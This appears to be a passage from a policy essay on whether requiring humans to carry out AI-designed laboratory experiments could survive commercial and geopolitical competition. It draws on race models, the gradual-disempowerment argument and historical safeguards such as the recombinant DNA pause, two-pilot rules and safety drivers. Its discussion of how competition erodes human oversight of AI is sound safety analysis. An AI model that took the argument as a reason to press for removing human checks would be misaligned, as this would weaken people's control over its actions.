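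Ginkgo and the US energy secretary opened the laboratory's first 13 carts in December 2025, and work on the full system has begun. It will cost about $485,000 per instrument. Even if it lasts ten years and needs no maintenance, that comes to $4.7 million a year, enough to employ 47 technicians at $100,000 each. To justify the price, the robots will have to do more than 47 people could, or do it faster or more consistently. Once the government has paid, a human-execution rule would leave it with expensive equipment it couldn't fully use, and the officials who ordered it would have a reason to oppose the rule.

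The official reasons include speed. A report from the White House science office, which Kelly quoted to investors, predicts that autonomous laboratories can "collapse discovery timelines by orders of magnitude". By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold reduction is possible only if the steps that robots and AI can't shorten take up no more than 1% of the original timeline. That might be true of some flow chemistry, but not of a study that requires mice to age.

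The White House also wants scientists to be able to run and replicate experiments from anywhere in the country. Kelly puts more emphasis on rivalry, telling investors that the United States must become competitive with China and that "we're going to automate the laboratory work at the lab bench" to do it. In an earlier release, Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) quoted him as saying that President Trump's AI Action Plan called for AI-enabled cloud laboratories to keep the American bioeconomy competitive. Kelly has a commercial interest because he sells such laboratories, but the head of Lawrence Berkeley has also named China as the reason to go faster.

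China's State Council put science first among the areas covered by its AI Plus initiative in August 2025 and made faster discovery an explicit goal. Britain announced up to £8 million that year for OpenBind, a consortium that uses automated chemistry and X-rays to collect data on how drug molecules bind to proteins. The Institute of Science Tokyo plans to use thousands of laboratory robots, but not until 2040 or later. That date suggests that even an enthusiastic institution expects people to do much of the bench work for years.

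Public spending may also affect who can do laboratory work by hand. The National Science Foundation's programme will put Ginkgo's robots at Caltech, Northwestern and the University of Maryland. Kelly is pleased that graduate students there will learn to do science with robots instead of "slaving away at a lab bench", as he did. If many universities did the same, fewer scientists would learn manual techniques, and a country that later wanted to require humans to carry out experiments might not have enough skilled people.

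### Competition from cheap human labour

The competitors that Ginkgo and Warp most want to beat are Chinese contractors, which rely heavily on human labour. After finding a promising molecule, a drug company often makes hundreds or thousands of variants to improve its effect and reduce side effects. Stanciuc reports that drugmakers have long sent this work to Chinese contractors, especially WuXi AppTec, because they are cheaper and faster. Kelly describes Ginkgo's automation as a possible way to compete with lower-cost Chinese labour.

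Customers who could afford automation have paid people on another continent to make thousands of molecules, a repetitive job that should favour robots. This is the strongest commercial evidence that manual laboratory work can compete. A contractor with enough chemists working in parallel can have a high throughput even if each chemist is slow. Contractors use machines too, so the comparison isn't purely between people and robots.

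Kelly illustrated the preference for contract labour with an anonymous Reddit post by a laid-off American bench scientist. The scientist wrote that a start-up's chief executive had said he hired nobody for bench work in the United States and outsourced all of it to China. The story is second-hand, and Kelly chose it because it helped his case. He also cited a Wall Street Journal article on drugs that companies buy from biotech start-ups. Chinese start-ups supplied almost none of these drugs five years ago, 48% in 2025 and more than half in early 2026. Cheap laboratory labour may be one cause of that rise, but the figures don't show how much it contributed compared with other causes, such as government support or faster clinical trials.

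Customers could turn to robots for political reasons even if Chinese chemists remain cheaper. In June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to a list of companies it links to China's military, although a judge blocked the listing in August. Weil says some drugmakers also worry about sharing sensitive data with Chinese contractors. American companies that want to move the work back to the United States have to pay American wages or automate, and most of the new money is going into automation.

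An international rule requiring humans to carry out experiments would therefore hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. It would take away the technology American companies hope will offset their higher wages, while Chinese contractors could keep much of their present advantage. The American government might refuse to sign even if each side were sure the other would obey. A rule covering only dangerous experiments would avoid most of this problem, because it wouldn't apply to ordinary drug chemistry.

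### Which buyers would resist the safeguard

Prestige is probably the easiest motive to satisfy while keeping human execution. A university or government that wants an impressive robotic laboratory can use it for experiments the rule doesn't cover. Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry, for example, has 60,000 square feet of laboratory space and more than 80 major instruments, according to Huerta and colleagues. People could design enough experiments to keep it busy.

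Reproducibility is a better reason for laboratories to want robots, since a machine can repeat the same movement thousands of times and record each one. But people could come closer to this than they usually do if laboratories filmed the bench, logged every volume from electronic pipettes and had a second technician repeat important results. Most buyers who mainly want reliable records could probably accept the safeguard, at some extra cost.

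Data for training AI is harder to classify. A company that wants a large, fixed set of measurements cares about throughput and can hire more people or take longer. A company whose model learns by choosing an experiment, seeing the result and choosing again has to wait for every cycle, so human execution could slow its training considerably. Von Maltzahn says that Lila's models improve as they train on more data from its autonomous laboratories, which makes Lila much closer to the second case. AI developers are also becoming customers for this kind of data. Ginkgo says that OpenAI uses Ginkgo's robots to generate it.

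Some companies buy robots mainly to reduce costs and may do no research at all. Pharma Manufacturing's *Multiply Labs raises $75M in Series B funding for robotic biomanufacturing* reports Multiply Labs' claims that its robots cut the cost per dose of a cell therapy by 74% and reduce the risk of contamination. A rule about AI-designed experiments wouldn't apply to a factory that makes an approved treatment, so investment in better laboratory robots would continue even if the rule were strict. Research laboratories could adopt those robots quickly if the rule ended.

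Where labour cost does affect research, someone else can cover it. If human execution adds $2 million a year to a laboratory's wage bill, a government that wants the safeguard could pay that amount, or customers could pay higher prices if all suppliers faced the same rule. The laboratory would have reason to complain about the cost, but the cost wouldn't by itself make it uncompetitive.

When each experiment depends on the previous result, a subsidy can't produce results sooner once the laboratory has hired all the people it can use. Companies that need results before their competitors would therefore fight the safeguard hardest, and Lila is an obvious example, given its stated strategy. Ginkgo would fight it too, even if its customers weren't in a hurry, because the safeguard would ban many of the uses Ginkgo sells its machines for.

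## Models of competition: when rivals drop a costly safeguard

Lila and Ginkgo have commercial reasons to oppose a human-execution safeguard. But even a laboratory that believes in the safeguard might drop it if it expected to lose to a rival with robots. Economists and political scientists study this kind of pressure with race models, in which they reduce competition to a few variables and work out what each competitor would do.

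### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. They note that the model also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of capability. When it is large, differences in ability usually outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners.
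- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 in a disaster.

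Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the benefit is ε × s × e/µ. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the benefit equals the cost:

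s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5 in the two-team race, both teams choose complete safety.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. The strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. It would then get s − Δ on average, compared with s × (1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e. With enmity e at 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can keep its safety at 0.6 without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake, and one that is 0.5 ahead can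 be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

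More enmity between teams never lowers the risk, and adding teams usually raises it. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The modellers were surprised to find that the risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than when they have such knowledge.

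The result about knowledge depends partly on their assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a two-state version. They call a race more decisive when a small lead has a larger effect on the chance of winning. In this model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Sharing information about capabilities makes a race safer than keeping it private, unless decisiveness is high. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and cut more corners when they learn that they are close.

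In these models, each unit of safety lowers every team's score by the same amount, whereas human execution hardly slows a mouse study but slows flow chemistry nearly fivefold. The models also assume that safety prevents disasters, and it is uncertain how many dangerous experiments a technician would notice or refuse. They can therefore help explain when laboratories would abandon human execution, but not how much harm would follow.

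### Two laboratories and one prize

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Two equally good laboratories compete for a prize of 100, such as the value of a patent, and each chooses human or robotic execution. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one uses robots, it wins 80% of the time. Their average winnings are:

| | B uses people | B uses robots |
|---|---|---|
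| A uses people | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 80 |
| A uses robots | A 80, B 20 | A 50, B 50 |

A and B each gain 30 by using robots, whatever the other does. If robots cost each laboratory 10 per race, both still switch, and each ends up with 40 instead of the 50 it would have if both kept using people. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a rule requires people to do the laboratory work and an inspector catches a violator half the time, the penalty must exceed 60 for the average penalty to outweigh the violator's gain of 30 before the cost of the robots. If robots raise the chance of winning only to 52%, the gain is 2 and any penalty above 4 is enough. A laboratory could probably pay a fine of 4% of the prize and continue, while a fine of 60% might bankrupt a start-up, and a regulator might hesitate to impose it.

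A regulator could also take away the prize. If the prize is worth 100, a violator who wins 80% of the time but forfeits half of those wins averages 40, less than the 50 it would get by obeying, so no fine is necessary. This works for a patent but not for knowledge, which nobody can take back.

The two laboratories might also keep using people for lab work without a regulator if they expect to compete repeatedly and can see what the other did last time. Suppose robots cost 10 per race, and each laboratory will use people until the other switches to robots, then use robots in every later race. Switching first brings in an extra 20 once but costs 10 in every later race. It is unprofitable if the chance of another race after each one is more than two in three. A start-up that expects a single discovery to decide whether it survives has much less reason to hold back.

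### From slower cycles to lost races

The price of the safeguard doesn't translate directly into a chance of winning. One simple assumption is that research works like a lottery, in which every cycle has the same small chance of producing the discovery. A laboratory that runs P times as many cycles then wins with probability P/(P + 1). Applied to the three invented laboratories from the arithmetic of the research cycle, with AI doing the thinking, this gives:

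| Invented laboratory | Price of the safeguard | Chance of winning after switching alone | Penalty needed if detection is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse study | 1.06 | 51.5% | 3 |
| Ordinary cell work | 1.99 | 67% | 33 |
| Fast flow chemistry | 4.80 | 83% | 66 |

The mouse study and flow chemistry come close to the 52% and 80% in the example. In a pure lottery, a human-run laboratory could also restore equal chances by hiring more teams, since no cycle has to wait for another. The safeguard would then cost it money without lowering its chance of winning.

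Luck matters less when winning takes many steps. If the winner needs ten such discoveries, each building on the one before, a laboratory that is twice as fast wins about 94% of the time instead of 67%, and the penalty needed to deter it rises from 33 to 87. In the extreme case, both laboratories follow the same known path and the faster one always wins, even if the safeguard slows its rival by only 6%.

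Keeping the delay small therefore protects the safeguard only when luck plays a large part in who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas, and high when they are improving an existing technology. By that reasoning, human laboratory work should last longer in the search for a treatment for a poorly understood disease than in a contest to make a known protein more cheaply.

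### The cost of waiting for people

Most arguments that competition will push people out of AI-run work are informal. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, starts from a proposal to confine AI to answering questions while people carry out every action. Gwern calls such a system a tool AI, and one that acts for itself an agent AI. Human laboratory work is a partial version of the proposal, because the AI may still choose the experiments.

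Gwern argues on economic grounds that, by Amdahl's law, the benefit of removing the person grows as the software improves. In high-speed trading, where a person might account for half the delay, a firm may eventually accept a replacement that is much faster but worse in other respects. Trading is an extreme case, though, because it has no long waits like the 20-hour incubations in laboratory work.

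People can also become less reliable than the machines they work with. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, human players at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. If robots come to pipette more accurately than technicians, having technicians do the work will make it less accurate as well as slower. The failures at Genentech and PNNL suggest that this hasn't yet happened across laboratory work in general.

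Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect. This is a serious objection to making an AI learn from whatever data people give it, but a much weaker one to having people carry out the AI's experiments. A technician can run exactly the experiment the AI asked for, so the AI still chooses its data and loses only time and throughput. He also concedes that law and fear of rare catastrophes may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

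### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation to function. As machines become better substitutes for people, institutions have less reason to serve those interests. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seizing power, because organisations that keep people in their roles are outcompeted by those that don't.

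Kulveit and colleagues discuss the economy, culture and states, and mention research only as another field to which their argument might apply. It fits laboratory work quite well. One hope for having humans carry out experiments is that an AI that needs technicians will remain dependent on human cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why that dependence is valuable and why competition would erode it.

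They list four incentives for businesses to replace people. Competition penalises firms that insist on strict human oversight. AI can be copied, while a human expert needs years of training. Firms that employ people face taxes and labour regulations that don't apply to AI. If firms and workers expect a task to be automated, they stop investing in the skills it requires, so fewer people can do the work and automation becomes harder to avoid.

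Copying is a weaker incentive at the bench than in an office, because a laboratory can copy a protocol for free but has to buy each robot. The fourth incentive may be stronger at the bench, because manual technique takes practice, and expecting robots to take over could discourage students from learning it long before the robots are ready.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss of human roles but none that slows it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise against it, and sometimes reverse it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people may decline to walk through. After a laboratory accident, for example, technicians' unions, funders or frightened neighbours could demand human control.

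The criticism is a fair warning against treating automation as inevitable, but it somewhat understates what Kulveit and colleagues considered. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies enriched by automation would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička shows that resistance is plausible, but not that it would be strong enough. Neither side quantifies the pressure to automate or the resistance to it, so their arguments can't settle how long a particular safeguard would last.

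### Why a laboratory might keep people at the bench

A leader can use part of its lead for safety, as in the race model where everyone knows everyone's capability. Human execution adds six days per cycle in all three invented laboratories, so a one-year head start covers about 61 cycles. A robotic rival would catch up in 96 days in flow chemistry and 370 days in cell work. In mouse research it would take 16 years, by which time other things would surely have decided the race. A lead in flow chemistry or cell work therefore allows a limited period of caution, but only if the leader chooses to use it that way.

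Firms also bear some of the harm they cause. If robotic execution adds a 1% chance of a serious accident in the two-laboratory example, the accident would have to cost the laboratory more than 3,000 to cancel a gain of 30, or more than 200 to cancel a gain of 2. A company can't lose more than it owns, so in the first case liability would deter only a firm worth at least 30 times the prize. Most of the damage from an escaped pathogen would also fall on other people.

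A better reason for optimism is that the loser of a scientific race often still gains something. The second company to develop a drug for a disease can still sell it, and a second study can confirm or extend the first. Suppose the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 80% is then worth only 6 instead of 30, and the necessary penalty falls from 60 to 12. Where one patent blocks all the alternatives, the original figures still apply.

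Publication also reduces a rival's lead. If a robotic laboratory published every result 100 days after discovering it, and a human-run laboratory could use the results immediately, the human-run laboratory would never be more than 100 days behind. Results can also spread in the other direction, as when the GPT-5 protein project received the preprint from Olsen's human-run project. But companies can keep results secret or patent them, and a laboratory that knows its rivals will copy its discoveries has less reason to pay for either human execution or robots.

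These replies can be put together in one condition. Let q be a laboratory's chance of winning if it alone switches to robots, W the winner's reward, L the loser's, d the chance of detection, F the penalty, h the added chance of an accident, H the laboratory's own loss from it, and k the extra cost of robots. For equally matched laboratories, switching pays if:

(q − ½) × (W − L) > d × F + h × H + k

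If robots save more in wages than they cost, k is negative, and a laboratory may switch even when it has no rival.

### How people behave in a race

The condition assumes that people weigh average gains against average losses. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people choose. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but increased that player's risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

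Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option, contrary to the preregistered prediction. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The other player's last move mattered much more. In an analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next round.

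The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. Being ahead reduced unsafe choices when both players had just played safe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and these analyses were not planned beforehand. A game played by individuals for small sums also can't show how a company's board would behave.

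Still, the strong response to the opponent's behaviour suggests credible evidence that rivals are obeying might do more to preserve the safeguard than a bigger fine would. A false rumour that rivals are disobeying could also do damage. In another model of technology races, Han warns that belief in a race may lead people to cut corners whether or not the race is real.

### Rivalry between states

A government can change the incentives of the laboratories under its control by fining violators or refusing them patents, but no comparable authority stands above governments. States also can't leave the competition as a company can leave a market, and they may regard a rival's success as a threat to their security, which corresponds to high enmity in the models. However, a state can pay people to do the laboratory work for as long as it likes, whereas a company may run out of money.

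*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The strongest version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, which would be worse for either state than losing.

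In the model, a close race is the most dangerous when enmity is moderate or the lagging state has little chance of success, because that state then waits until it has caught up. If enmity is high and the laggard's existing technology gives it a real chance, it gambles on that technology, and the danger falls if it catches up. The leader may also deploy early to stop the laggard from causing a disaster.

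If enmity is high and only one country adopts human execution, its rival might automate and pull ahead, and the slower country might try to make up the difference by deploying its discoveries before it understands them. The safeguard would then have moved the risk from the laboratory to a later stage. This is an inference from the model, which doesn't include laboratories. Stafford and colleagues also assume that both states learn at the same average rate, whereas human execution would change the rate for the country that adopts it.

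The other main finding of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that making a risky technology safer can increase the overall danger, because states become willing to use it. The paper's example is weapons that choose their own targets. Military powers have held back from deploying them without a person in control, but a partial improvement in reliability might lead them to go ahead. Similarly, better screening software for robotic laboratories would make each automated experiment safer, but might also lead a government to give up human laboratory work while serious risks remained.

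Some rivalries between states are less hostile than this. In the model, lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster, and a state that doesn't regard its rival's victory as catastrophic has less reason to gamble. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a possible bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Whether the bargain holds without outside enforcement depends on how far behind the laggard is. Countries could try something similar by sharing the results of automated research with those that leave dangerous experiments to humans.

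### The assumptions that decide the outcome

Whether competition removes the safeguard depends most on how much speed a laboratory gains by replacing human workers with robots, how reliably the faster laboratory wins, and how much more the winner gets than the loser. If any of these is close to zero, switching to robots brings almost no competitive gain, and a small penalty or the cost of the robots is enough to prevent it. If all three are large, only a heavy penalty or a very good chance of detection will prevent the switch.

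The gain in speed is the easiest to measure, by comparing time records from human-run and robotic laboratories. Sales of the second and third drugs for the same disease would show how much a loser still earns. How much speed determines the winner is harder to measure, but historians could look at past races between laboratories and count how often the laboratory with faster experiments made the discovery. Competitors are easy to count in a small field, unless some of them work in secret.

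No one can directly measure enmity between states. Governments have reasons to misrepresent their intentions and progress, and they can also be wrong about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the Manhattan Project, and that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

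## How costly safeguards have fared under competition

Race models predict that competitors will drop a safeguard once the gain from dropping it outweighs the penalty. Real competitors have sometimes done so, but they have also kept costly safeguards for decades. Four cases resemble human laboratory work closely enough to compare: the pause on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s, the rule that an airliner needs two pilots, the safety driver in a self-driving car, and AI companies' promises to stop training under certain conditions. In each case it matters who imposed the safeguard, how much of a burden it was, whether it bound every rival, whether anyone could see a breach, and what happened in the end.

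### The pause on recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used this technique to put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

A year later, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted they had no evidence of actual harm and that some worthwhile research would be delayed or lost. They included Cohen and Boyer, who were ahead in the field and had a lot to lose from a pause.

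Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. No violation is known, but nobody inspected laboratories to check. The field was small, and scientists who broke the pause could hardly have published their results without revealing that they had done so. A company that kept its results secret would have been harder to catch, but few companies were doing this work yet.

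The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists (Time's *Doomsday* counts 134) met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that the research should continue under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued those rules in July 1976.

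The rules matched the precautions to the danger, from ordinary good practice for the mildest experiments to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out for the most dangerous. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened *E. coli*, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Weakened bacteria protect the public even when a technician makes a mistake, and once a laboratory has them, they probably add little time to an experiment. Technical safeguards of this kind might one day compete with human execution.

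The NIH could withhold money from scientists who broke its rules, but this didn't threaten companies that didn't need its grants. Congress considered several bills and passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted an ordinance in 1977 that also covered private laboratories, so the National Library of Medicine is wrong to say that no state or local proposal became law. From 1980, the NIH let companies submit their plans for review voluntarily.

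Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), a history of the race to make insulin in bacteria, shows how the NIH's rules worked once companies and universities were competing. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the public found out months later from an article in *Science*. The following year, Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard flew to a British military laboratory because the rules required the strictest containment for the human insulin gene. The trip failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech and its partners, who won the race, had built the gene chemically, a method that didn't require the same containment.

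The rules slowed one method much more than another, though they were only one reason Genentech won. A human-execution rule could have a similar effect if it covered only experiments designed by AI. A company might get around the rule by having a scientist make a small change to each design and claiming that a person had designed it.

The NIH began to relax its recombinant DNA rules substantially at the end of 1978, mainly because several years had passed without the feared accidents, which suggested that the dangers were small. Commercial interest may also have hurried the change. The episode is good evidence that scientists will give up months of work for safety, even without a law. It doesn't show whether they would have held back for ten years if the danger had turned out to be real and a rival company had been ignoring it.

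The episode is also mixed evidence about the value of having people at the bench. Paul Berg held off on his own experiments because Robert Pollack, a colleague at another institution, worried about them. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg knew that many of the researchers entering the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses more as chemical reagents and weren't used to microbiologists' precautions. These scientists did their own laboratory work, but someone else had to raise the safety concern.

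### Two pilots in the cockpit

In the 1950s, an airline cockpit crew could include a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Better equipment later replaced the last three. American pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that the new jets were safe with two, and flight engineers disappeared as airlines replaced their older aircraft.

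Commercial aviation has kept the co-pilot so far. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights if the aircraft has more than nine passenger seats or is a turbojet, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to examine whether one pilot could be enough. Airbus expected to have the technology in some aircraft by 2025, and Forbes BiH reports that Airbus worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on a plan for long-haul flights with smaller crews.

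The most near-term proposal would keep two pilots on board but let one sleep while the other flew alone during the cruise. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest, and the manufacturers hoped flights would need fewer of them.

Rutten and colleagues studied this proposal through interviews, a survey and flight simulator experiments. In one simulated flight, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the mistake until the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. A person who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes, but if a cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has only 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask. The lone pilot could also fall ill. A colleague notices this within about 90 seconds on average, by seeing sweat or closing eyes or by asking a question, and the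 researchers found no sensor that detected illness as well as a colleague does.

EASA concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the proposal was as safe as flying with two pilots, which is a weaker claim than saying it would be more dangerous. For several of the risks, Rutten and colleagues couldn't estimate how well the new systems would work because the manufacturers hadn't supplied the details. The missing information counted against the manufacturers because they wanted the change. If the unions had needed to prove that a lone pilot was dangerous, it might have counted against keeping the co-pilot.

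Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reported that EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) dates the negative finding to June 2025. Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, describes a change of heart, but EASA says the result was expected. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new "smart cockpit" technology on flights with two pilots, and would consider smaller crews only if that technology improved safety.

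A second pilot adds to an airline's costs but doesn't slow its flights. If a pilot cost $200 per flight hour and the whole aircraft cost $10,000 per hour (both figures are invented), removing the second pilot would save 2%. The airline could then sell slightly cheaper tickets, but it couldn't outpace its rivals as a robotic laboratory can.

It is doubtful that smaller crews would even save airlines much money. Supporters expect lower spending on salaries and training, but Rutten and colleagues found that most of an airline's costs wouldn't change. Airlines would have to pay for additional automation and training, and would see little benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts. The two-pilot rule may therefore have lasted partly because airlines had little to gain from abandoning it.

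The two-pilot rule also has organised defenders. Pilots' unions launched a joint campaign called "Safety Starts with 2" in June 2023, and ALPA's *RCO update the fight to keep two pilots on the flight deck* (2025) describes their work with regulators, lawmakers and the public. The unions want to protect their members' jobs as well as passengers, so they have a reason to keep campaigning when nobody else is paying attention.

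US regulators recently brought back a second-pilot requirement that they had waived for some owners. For 40 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had granted exemptions that let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, about 1,250 aircraft according to Comoglio's *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (2026). In September 2026 it stopped issuing exemptions and announced that it would withdraw existing ones. *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a review begun in 2024 had found missing records, improper training and falsified checks. Of 14 organisations holding one type of exemption, 13 had lost it or failed to get it extended.

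The FAA also cited the exempted jets' accident rate, which over 18 years was about twice that of lighter Citations that also flew with one pilot. This comparison doesn't show how much a second pilot would have helped, because neither group had one. The violations of the exemption's conditions are more relevant to laboratories, because such violations are harder to see than crashes. The false paperwork went unnoticed or unpunished until the agency looked closely.

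### The driver who watches the software

A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car and takes over if the software makes a mistake. California began requiring safety drivers in tests on public roads in 2014. In 2018 it started offering permits for testing without one. To get a permit, a company had to certify that the car could drive itself under the chosen conditions, keep a communication link to a remote operator, and give the police a plan for dealing with the car. Waymo received the first of these permits that October. Companies that wanted to charge passengers needed a further permit from another state agency.

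The safeguard therefore came with a procedure for ending it, and companies had good reason to use it. If a taxi runs 20 hours a day and a driver costs $25 an hour, the driver costs $182,500 a year, which may be more than the car costs. A remote helper on the same wage who looks after 20 cars costs $9,125 per car. As a share of total cost, that saving is far larger than an airline could get by removing a co-pilot. Remote help resembles the arrangement at the A-Lab, where a student logs in from bed when a robot jams, because in both cases a person remains available but no longer sets the pace.

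Companies could also look for a more lenient regulator. In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a California permit. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor welcomed the company. Uber's cars there initially carried two employees, but the company cut this to one in late 2017. In March 2018, one of its cars hit and killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

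The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works. A safety driver has almost nothing to do, so the protection can fail long before anybody notices. Human laboratory work has the advantage that the experiment stops if the technician stops working, whereas Uber's car kept going. However, the technician may still pay no attention to what the experiment is for.

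Waymo had meanwhile begun testing cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat, and in 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public there. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver and had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than people driving in the same places. This is impressive, but the figures come from the company itself, and most of the miles came after it decided to remove the driver. The study also compares the cars with ordinary human drivers, so it doesn't show what a safety driver adds. Measuring that would require comparing Waymo's software alone with the same software supervised by an attentive person. Similarly, a proper laboratory trial would have to vary only who does the physical work.

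Competition seems to have influenced Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, more visibly. Cruise had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue in 2025 and was expanding into one city after another. In August 2023, California let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise didn't make the dragging clear to regulators at first.

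Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits but still let it test with safety drivers. Waymo was allowed to keep operating without them. The state could act quickly because the crash happened in public and every driverless car in California needed its permission. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business at the end of 2024, while Waymo kept growing.

### Pledges and pauses at AI companies

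AI companies, unlike airlines, compete mainly on speed, so their safeguards are a closer parallel to human execution of laboratory work, which also slows progress. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, a change Transformer covered in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

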